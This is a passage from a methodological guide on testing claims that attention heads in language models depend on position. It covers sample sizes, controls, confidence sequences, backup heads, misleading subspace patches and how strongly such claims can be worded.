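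Varying the training seed means training a new model for each repetition, which takes a lot of compute, so claims about GPT-2 small usually concern a single set of weights.

### Prompts that share a template

Even thousands of prompts are not independent repetitions if they were made by putting different names into a few templates. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes a verb agree with its subject. A circuit here is the set of connections between components that matter most for the answer. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common between groups. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and in a second model,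 Pythia-160M.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. Let $n$ be the number of prompts, $m$ the number per template, and $\rho$ the share of the variance in effects that lies between templates. The prompts are then worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, an invented but moderate figure:

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective number |
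|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a claim extends beyond the five templates tested, using ten times as many prompts barely helps, and adding templates would help much more. If the claim covers only those five templates, more prompts do help, because they sample everything the claim is about. For the broader claim, a researcher can draw a new template for every trial, or average the results within each template and treat each average as one observation.

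### Controls

A large effect also needs a comparison, since almost any patch changes the output a little. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* used prompts in which each example has three arbitrary words, and the third repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). The experiment copied head activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one, then measured how often the model completed the pattern correctly. The symbolic induction heads, one group in the circuit, seem to carry the rule.

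The table shows accuracy on the ABA rule, with 200 prompts per cell. It includes the two controls mentioned earlier. One uses a donor with the same rule but different tokens (the shuffled donor). The other patches random heads from outside the circuit, in the same number and at the same positions as the circuit heads.

| Model | No patch | All circuit heads | Symbolic induction heads | Same heads, shuffled donor | Random heads |
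|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 87.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 94.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 95.5% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

In Llama, the shuffled donor worked as well as the normal one, so its symbolic induction heads don't need to carry the tokens' identity. In Gemma and Qwen, the shuffled donor produced only 69% and 52% of the normal donor's gain, and the rest presumably depends on particular tokens. Testing Llama alone would have made these heads look more abstract than they are in the other two models.

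Patching random heads lowered accuracy by 7.5 points in Gemma and raised it by 7 points in Llama, so a change of this size is weak evidence that a head belongs to a circuit. A single random set may also be unrepresentative, so it is better to draw many sets and compare the circuit's effect with the whole range. Even then, the patch may change the activations of random heads more or less than those of circuit heads. Another experiment in the same study added a vector to the residual stream and used a random vector of equal length as the control. The random vector didn't improve accuracy.

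Testing a claim about position requires a second donor alongside the shuffled one, with the same tokens in a different order. If an effect persists when the tokens change but differs when their order changes, it is unlikely to come from token identity or from a rule that both orders share.

### Predictions before results

Researchers who choose their controls after seeing the results can easily choose ones that their favoured explanation will pass. Munigety proposes a procedure with five stages: write down the predictions and the criteria for success, look for candidate features, intervene on them, repeat the interventions under changed conditions, and measure how well the features work as monitors in a deployed system. Some of the predictions were safer than others. One was that patching would recover the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already published for GPT-2's indirect-object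 task, so that prediction's success is weak evidence for the procedure.

In the fourth stage, Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2's activations and found features that became active when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one of these features lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.89 on prompts where its name was the answer. With a new sentence structure, the features were still strongly active, but removing one lowered the logit difference by only 0.42. For the feature linked to "Sid", the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

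The same could happen to a head that attends to the same place in every new template, so a researcher has to repeat the patch as well as recompute the attention map.

Munigety's procedure includes taking the mean and variance of repeated results, but doesn't specify how many trials to run. One sweep over layers and positions used 30 pairs of prompts. Whether 30 is enough depends on what the researcher is estimating.

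### What the average is an average of

Asiaee writes the target as a mean over stated inputs and stated interventions:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; i\sim\Pi}\,[\,Y(x,i)\,]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1 for one input and one intervention. For the head at "waved", a draw from $D$ might be a random template with two random names, and a draw from $\Pi$ might be a move of 1 to 20 places, each equally likely. $Y$ could be 1 if the head's strongest attention stays at the old place and the patch moves the logit difference in the predicted direction, and 0 otherwise. If $\theta$ is 0.8, the prediction holds in 80% of such trials, but this doesn't mean position accounts for 80% of the head's behaviour.

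Changing $\Pi$ can change the result substantially. Asiaee removed half the units in one layer of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, keeping those whose activations varied most. Asiaee then exchanged activations between runs on two images and checked whether the reduced network still gave the same answer as the original. The two networks agreed in 99.0% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being exchanged, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Similarly, an average over token moves of one or two positions can't support a claim about moves of a hundred.

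Discarding prompts changes $D$. Researchers often keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, which is sensible but limits the claim to those prompts. This filter can also leave very few trials. When *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* applied it to a harder letter task, only 4 pairs of prompts remained with two examples in the prompt, and none remained for one group of heads with one example.

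### How many trials?

Suppose that a researcher chooses the number of trials $n$ in advance and draws each one independently. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between 0 and 1, then guarantees that the observed average lies within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

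For a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.0025} = \frac{3.689}{0.005} = 737.8$$

The researcher needs 738 trials. With 30 trials, the half-width would be 0.25, so an average of 0.7 would be compatible with anything from 0.45 to 0.95. Halving the half-width takes four times as many trials.

This covers one head chosen in advance. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and if each interval had a 5% chance of missing its true mean, about seven would miss on average. The heads that look best in a scan are also likely to be the ones that chance has favoured. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the heads, so $\delta$ becomes $0.05/144$:

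$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2 \times 144/0.05)}{0.005} = \frac{8.659}{0.005} = 1731.7$$

That means 1,732 prompts, or 2.3 times as many as for one head. The researcher can use the same prompts for every head, because the correction doesn't require the heads' results to be independent. But each prompt needs 144 separate patches, for a total of 249,408 patched runs. It takes less compute to choose one head on a first set of prompts and test it on 738 new ones.

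*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* used a permutation test instead of a Bonferroni correction. It randomly reversed the sign of each prompt pair's effects, recalculated every head's average, and recorded the largest average. After 5,000 rounds, a head counted as significant if its real average exceeded 95% of these maxima. Unlike Bonferroni, this test accounts for heads whose effects rise and fall together, but it assumes that a head with no average effect is equally likely to raise or lower the result.

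### Stopping when the result looks good

A researcher may check the results after 100 trials and stop if the interval already supports the claim. The interval's guarantee then fails, because it applies only to a number of trials chosen in advance. Averages fluctuate, and she is most likely to stop when a fluctuation favours the claim. If she checks ordinary 95% intervals, based on the normal distribution, at five equally spaced points, the chance that at least one misses the true mean is about 14%. If she checks at ten points, it is about 19%.

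A confidence sequence repairs this. It is a series of intervals, one for every $n$, which all contain $\theta$ together with probability at least $1-\delta$. The researcher can therefore check after each trial and stop whenever she likes. The simplest version gives trial $n$ its own share of the permitted error:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2} \qquad\qquad b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

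The shares add up to $\delta$ because $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. Splitting $\delta$ this way widens the interval. After 738 trials the half-width $b_n$ is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and it takes 4,172 trials to reach 0.05.

Asiaee also uses a version based on betting, which benefits when the scores vary little. For each candidate mean $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the scores will be above or below $m$. After $n$ trials she has

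$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_t\,(Y_t-m)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is her bet, chosen before she sees $Y_t$. If $m$ is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the chance that she ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method therefore rejects any $m$ for which she reaches 20. Suppose that every score is 1 and the candidate is 0.9. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, 0.5, each trial multiplies her money by 1.05, and she passes 20 after 62 trials. Asiaee's program starts with a bet of zero and took 64 trials when it compared a network with an identical copy of itself. The simpler sequence took 889.

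Asiaee then tested groups of heads from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The score was recovery, the share of a lost logit difference that returns when the heads' original activations replace those from an altered prompt:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{altered}}}{g_{\text{original}}-g_{\text{altered}}}$$

Here $g$ is the logit difference in each run, and Asiaee cuts off values below 0 or above 1. Each run stopped when the lower end of the 95% interval reached the target, with a limit of 2,000 trials:

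| Circuit | Average recovery | Trials to certify 0.90, simple sequence | Trials to certify 0.90, betting | Trials to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | not reached | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | not reached | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

Betting certified the 13-head circuit at 0.90 after 102 trials, while the simpler sequence needed 1,875. Betting needed only 102 because the scores varied little and their average was far above the target. For the 7-head circuit, whose average was only 0.009 above the stricter target, it needed 1,545.

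These results also aren't evidence about position, however narrow their intervals are. Three heads that copy names recovered almost as much as all 13, even though the three don't include the heads that detect the repetition and pass on where it occurred.

Running more trials like those that failed helps find counterexamples, but a plain average would then count them too often. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each trial by its intended probability divided by the probability actually used. If a move to the end of the text should make up 20% of trials but makes up 80%, each such trial gets a weight of 0.25. The weighted average then reflects the intended probabilities, but the method doesn't necessarily require fewer trials. To certify one borderline case in the digit network, ordinary random sampling took a median of 1,217 trials, while sampling that concentrated on past failures took 3,800.

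### Effects that reverse

Restricting recovery to between 0 and 1 makes the Hoeffding and betting methods usable, but it hides reversed effects. Munigety found an average recovery of −0.54 for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which means that restoring its original activation made the preference for the right name weaker. With the cut-off, this head would score 0, the same as a head that does nothing. (Munigety calls it a backup head, but the sign fits a copy suppression head better.)

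The cut-off can also make a patch with no average effect appear to have one. If a patch has a recovery of 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, the average is 0. Replacing every negative value with 0 raises the average to 0.25.

This is a serious problem for position claims because a move can push the output one way in some templates and the opposite way in others. In the verb task, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit chosen to encourage plural verbs in one prompt and found that it encouraged singular verbs in another. One solution is to allow scores from −1 to 1, but this doubles the range, so Hoeffding's bound requires four times as many trials (2,952) for the same half-width. Another is to count how often the effect has the predicted sign, which keeps the score between 0 and 1 but ignores the size of the effect.

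Dividing by the original gap causes a different problem, which is that a small gap inflates the score. A change of 0.5 in the logit difference is a tenth of a gap of 5, but five times a gap of 0.1. Wu and colleagues saw this in a measure of how far a circuit's behaviour departs from the full model's, where 0 is perfect. For one prompt, the measure was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections and about 80 for a larger circuit. The extreme values tended to occur in prompts where the full model's response was close to zero. It is therefore safer to report the raw change in the logit difference alongside the normalized score.

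### How much effects vary

Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst possible variation. Méloux and colleagues measured the actual variation in GPT-2 small by calculating the exact effect of patching each connection, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. At that ratio, about 96 independent prompts would give a 95% interval of plus or minus 10% of the mean. When they used a common gradient-based approximation of the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the two are equal, the same precision would take about 384 prompts, and the estimate would still include any systematic error from the approximation.

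Lists of important components vary more than their average scores suggest, because a small change in score can move a component across the cut-off for inclusion. Méloux and colleagues tested this with the bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement and using each to find a circuit. They measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56, at which two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

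When Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts instead, the average overlap was 0.80, but this average and the bootstrap average cover different tasks. The bootstrap average includes the verb task, which had no paraphrases and gave unusually stable circuits. Over the five model-task combinations with both measurements, the bootstrap average is 0.43. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its bootstrap overlap is above 0.8.

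Some connections recur despite the low overlap. Méloux and colleagues also varied the method's settings, which produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Of 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A claim about one well-chosen head may therefore be more stable than a claim about the whole circuit.

Replying to an earlier version of this work, Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should separate three kinds of variance:

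| Kind | What changes | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | New prompts from the same distribution | Partly an imprecise scoring method |
| Rephrasing | New templates | The model uses different circuits |
| Between samples | How well one circuit fits each prompt | Mostly division by a small number |

The paper's own scoring method gave overlap at least as high as the standard method did across four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000. Some of the instability therefore comes from the scoring method. But a better method can't remove variation between templates if the model processes them differently.

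The high overlap under paraphrase seems to conflict with the nearly disjoint circuits that Wu and colleagues found. A likely reason is that Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets before choosing a circuit, while Wu and colleagues chose a circuit for each prompt. An average over many templates can be stable even if few individual prompts resemble it. This is a reason to report the effect for each template, as well as the overall mean, when claiming that a head depends on position.

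### Shortcuts add their own errors

Scanning every head exactly takes hundreds of thousands of runs, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from gradients. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$ (here a vector, not an error probability) and $M$ is the output measure, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M\cdot\delta$$

The formula assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate throughout the patch. This is often wrong when attention shifts from one token to another. Suppose a patch changes a later head's log-odds between two names from 4 to −4. The weight on the first name falls from 0.98 to 0.02, a change of −0.96. But the weight hardly responds to small changes in the log-odds at the starting point, so the linear estimate is only −0.14. A test that moves a token may produce a shift this large.

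Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared such estimates with exact patching. They also tested a correction that adds half of $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes. In the example above, this correction brings the estimate to −0.69. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column divides the patch into five steps and corrects each one:

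| Model and task | No correction | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, greater-than | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

More prompts would make these estimates less noisy but wouldn't remove the systematic error. The correction can also increase the error, and in one case a single step more than doubled it.

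Head 4.11 in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect on the indirect-object task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but it also attends strongly to the previous token. A researcher who tested only the top 20 heads from attribution patching would have missed one of GPT-2's clearest positional heads.

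To find unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 for this ratio caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and about a third of the flagged estimates were that wrong. Head 4.11 scored 1.32, so the check would have caught it. Flagged heads and the heads named in the final claim should get exact patches.

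### A protocol for a position claim

1. Name the head, the attending token and the kind of position: absolute position, relative distance or order slot. Write down where attention should go after the move and which way the logit difference should change.
2. State the templates, names, moves and donor prompts, and how often each will occur. Decide in advance which prompts to exclude.
3. Use one set of prompts to choose the head. If attribution patching narrows the choice, check the flagged heads exactly. Keep a separate set for the test.
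4. For each trial, draw a new template, new names and a new move. Measure attention with the original token and a replacement, each in the old place and the new one. Then patch the head's output in both directions.
5. Run the controls on the same trials: donors with the same arrangement but different tokens, donors with the same tokens in another order, and many random sets of heads at the same positions.
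6. For a half-width of 0.05 on a score from 0 to 1, plan 738 independent trials for one head, or 1,732 for a scan of 144. To check the results along the way, use a confidence sequence from the start. If templates repeat, count templates as well as prompts.
7. Report the mean with its interval, the raw change in the logit difference, the share of trials where the effect reversed, and the results for each template and distance.
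8. Repeat the test in a second model, and with another training seed if one is available, before making a claim about transformers in general.

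## How can a careful test still give the wrong answer?

More trials narrow the interval around an average, but they don't correct an error that affects every trial the same way. Later heads may hide a real effect, or a patch may create an effect that never occurs in a normal run. Even a correct measurement can fit several explanations, or hold only for the test prompts.

### Other heads take over

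Wang and colleagues knocked out GPT-2's three name mover heads at once by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads copy the right name to the output, because other heads had taken over. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest direct effect after the knockout and called them backup name movers. In normal runs, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and two mainly copied the repeated name.

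One guess was that models can compensate for a lost component because they were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards a model for coping without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that one attention layer can compensate for the loss of another even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

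*Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how much each later head in GPT-2 contributed to the recovery after the name movers were knocked out. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, both copy suppression heads, accounted for 39% of it. Without the name movers, these two heads have less to suppress, so they reduce the logit difference less and part of it returns. Other heads had no large negative effect in normal runs but began to add to the logit difference after the knockout.

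The size of the repair is easy to calculate. If a head's direct effect on a logit is $D$ and removing the head changes the logit by $\Delta L$, then

$$\text{repair} = \Delta L + D$$

If a head's direct effect is 2.0 but ablating it lowers the output by only 0.5, the repair is 1.5, and a test that records only the output misses three quarters of the head's contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair in Pythia-1B over a million tokens and found incomplete repair for many heads in later layers. Repair occurred even for heads in the last layer. No attention or MLP layers follow those heads, so the likely cause is the final normalization, the only remaining step that can respond to the change.

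A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a head. It helps to report the direct effect as well, and to repeat the test with path patching, which prevents other heads from responding.

Wang and colleagues also used a broader check called completeness. They removed the same heads from their proposed circuit and from the full model, then compared the remaining logit differences. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should stay close. They did for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but a deliberate search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The 26-head circuit therefore leaves something out. A smaller circuit without the backup heads had matched the intact model more closely, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so a good match on normal runs is weak evidence of completeness.

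### A patch can open an unused route

Some tests replace only one direction within an activation, as distributed alignment search does. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h_{\text{donor}} - v\cdot h)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the expected answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first hidden value varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input through. Patching from a donor with input 5 into a recipient with input 1 gives:

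| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Donor | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch along $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The direction in the last row lies halfway between the axes of $h_1$ and $h_2$. The two runs differ along it only because $h_1$ differs, but patching along it raises both $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 2. The change in $h_1$ doesn't affect the output, but the change in $h_2$ adds 4 to it. The output is the same as if the patch had replaced the input, even though $h_3$ never changed.

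Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small, using the position signal from the indirect-object task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads that send the signal and the name movers that use it, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. It has 3,072 hidden values and an output of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation can't affect anything later. Distributed alignment search learned one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer. The donors had the two names in the opposite order. In the table, a drop of 100% removes the model's preference for the right name, and a larger drop reverses it:

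| What they replaced at the last token | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

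Discarding the part of the MLP direction that can't affect the output should make no difference if the direction carried the signal, but it cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both comparisons. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, Makelov and colleagues could still find a direction with a stronger effect than the original MLP direction, which is evidence against the idea that such a direction reveals what the model learned.

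Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test can also reject a good direction. In the small network, the part of $h_3$ that can affect the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only a fifth of the effect remains, and $h_3$ looks like an illusion too.

This result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the patch gives 5 and $h_3$ passes. (Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the failure worse.) But the suspect direction then passes too, because in a network with one output, the useful part of either direction points along $(0, 2, 1)$. Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than $h_3$ keeps. The small network shows how the problem arises, but it can't show that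 the test detects it.

Wu and colleagues also regard 4.2% flipped answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing an answer, for example when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Percentages can mislead in this way when the starting difference is small, but GPT-2 starts with an average logit difference of about 3.5, so the patch removed roughly 1.6. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a shift matters because several components usually contribute to the same signal.

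Counting only flipped answers can hide a head's contribution. When Wu and colleagues learned a direction in one head of layer 8 at a time, no answers flipped, and heads 8.6 and 8.10 together flipped fewer than 20%. By that measure, no single head carries the position signal, although the heads carry it jointly.

Both sides accept the experimental results, including Wu and colleagues' 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. They disagree over whether an effect through a normally constant direction is an illusion or a fact about how the network represents information. A claim that a head depends on position is about what the head does when the model runs normally, so an effect through a route that is inactive in normal runs doesn't support it, whether or not the effect is called an illusion. Replacing a head's whole output avoids this particular problem because the head then passes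 on an output it produced in the donor run.

### Activations the model never produces

Patching along $h_3$ in the small network also creates an unnatural state, because $h_1$ and $h_3$ are equal in every normal run. An unfamiliar activation therefore does not by itself show that a patch used the wrong route.

It is hard to intervene on activations without pushing them outside their natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simplified case in which natural activations lie within a distance $r$ of a centre. For example, if the centre is the origin and $r = 1$, copying the first coordinate of a donor at $(0.8, 0)$ into a recipient at $(0, 0.8)$ gives $(0.8, 0.8)$, which is 1.13 from the centre and so outside the natural range. The paper also measured the distance between natural and altered activations for several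 common methods and found that they diverge in practice.

Some of this divergence is harmless because later layers don't use it. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can recognize the harmful kind by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway had a threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt produced, so it stayed inactive until an intervention pushed the value past that threshold. Switching the pathways off then showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

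They ran about 1.4 million interventions on verb agreement and on the choice between "he" and "she". The table gives the chance that a check rates a wrong-route success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks:

| Check | Pathway pushes single neurons outside their normal range | Only the combination of neurons is unusual |
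|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limit later neurons to their normal range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Also move later layers towards natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Checking the distance from natural activations often did worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest this is because a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, while genuine successes often need a larger change. Restricting later neurons to values from normal runs with the same answer, and measuring how much of the logit difference disappears, worked much better, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its usual range.

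Searching for a direction makes the problem worse. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes went through the more visible kind of planted pathway. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural later activations reduced this share to under 5%.

In the unmodified models, the second check flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, and at most 0.3% on GPT-2's indirect-object task. These low rates suggest that few successes relied on pathways that push single neurons out of range, since the check caught 80 to 94% of planted cases of that kind. They are weak evidence about the other kind, because the check caught at most 2.6% of those planted cases. However, when Liu and Chen barred the search from the most obvious directions in an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the check flagged about 30% of the search's successes on verb agreement.

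All of these interventions replaced vectors in the residual stream, so they don't test exchanged keys or altered position indices. For those edits, the best available check is probably to make the same move in ordinary text and see whether the results agree.

### Several explanations can fit

Suppose a network computes $x - x + x$ and stores the three terms separately. With input 1, replacing either the first or the third term with 5 gives an output of 5. A researcher who patches only the first term could conclude that it carries the input, and one who patches only the third could conclude the same about that term. Repeating either patch won't show which term is "the" mechanism, because both descriptions are correct.

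The evidence from a careful test can fit more than one explanation, a problem called non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied this problem in networks so small that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

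Evidence from larger models is more mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different components but interchangeable functions in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable. If circuits are interchangeable, a claim about what the model computes may still hold even when a claim about a particular head doesn't. Otherwise, choosing a different method could change both claims.

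*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In one experiment, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with values from other inputs. Repeating a test with a different kind of replacement is therefore more informative than repeating it with the same kind.

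The rival explanations for a position claim are often easy to identify. For example, swapping two names can't distinguish "the second name" from "the name after *and*", however many names one tries. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available interventions can't tell apart. Shrinking the class requires an edit for which the explanations predict different results.

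Patching is an intervention, which is the second rung of the causal ladder. It can't show that the edited component is the only mechanism. The third rung concerns counterfactuals, such as whether the model would have answered differently on the same prompt if "Bob" had stood elsewhere. Rerunning the prompt with a patch answers that question only for the exact vector the researcher inserted. It doesn't show that the vector represents "Bob" in another place with nothing else changed.

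An intervention supports a claim about a mechanism only under further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching: the tested components cover all the causal routes, the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and the output measure reflects the property in question. Backup heads violate the first, and the MLP direction in GPT-2 violates the second.

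Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four didn't state any. A second audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were very unlikely to find one. Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. The criteria also seem harsh in places. For example, the audit records no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues, although their completeness test directly checked the first assumption and their circuit failed it.

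Their practical advice is still sensible. Researchers should say whether their claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

### Heads behave differently on ordinary text

Test prompts usually have a narrow format, so they may miss other things a head does. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied several heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 using *HeadVis*, a tool for examining attention heads across many texts. Earlier work had described one of these heads as measuring line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broader text, it also attended between the pieces of long words and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

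If the only test prompts were years, this head would look like a previous-token head, because the token it attends to is always one place back. Varying the year showed that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. There had been no sign of this cut-off in the attention maps or in an analysis of individual examples.

Another head seemed to attend to whichever item didn't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended to the word "a", which has nothing to do with places.

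An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian nonprofit to the token "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, while the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. If someone had replaced "a" with another short word and the attention had stayed the same, the head would have looked positional, even though it was responding to content stored at that position.

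A narrow test can also lead researchers to name a head too narrowly. One head known for selecting answers in multiple-choice questions had no such questions among its strongest examples. Luger and colleagues think it more generally finds content the model is about to repeat, though they aren't fully convinced. Researchers can guard against this problem by collecting ordinary passages where a head attends most strongly and turning some of them into new tests before naming it.

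### How strongly can one word a position claim?

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, grade the evidence for a feature's role in a model. Behavioural changes without adequate controls count as weak evidence, a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate, and tests that also examine alternative routes as stronger. The same order suits claims about heads. The table below applies it to a head that seems to attend to the previous token:

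| Evidence | Strongest justified wording |
|---|---|
| Attention maps | "In these texts, the head gives most of its attention to the previous token." |
| Swaps of two tokens | "When these tokens trade places, the head's attention stays at the same places." |
| Moves and replacements that separate the kinds of position | "For the tested tokens and distances, the head attends one place back, whichever token is there." |
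| Exchanged keys or altered position indices | "With these artificial inputs, the head's attention follows the position we assigned." |
| A patch of the head's whole output from the moved text | "On these prompts, the resulting change in the head's output changes the logit difference by this amount." |
| The same patch with no effect | "On these prompts, this patch doesn't change the logit difference while later components can respond." |
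| A patch along a learned direction | "Editing this direction changes the answer as a change of position would." |
| Moves, replacements and whole-output patches, with checks for backup heads and rival explanations, repeated on ordinary text | "In this model and on this kind of text, the head attends to the previous token because of its relative distance, and the model uses what it copies." |
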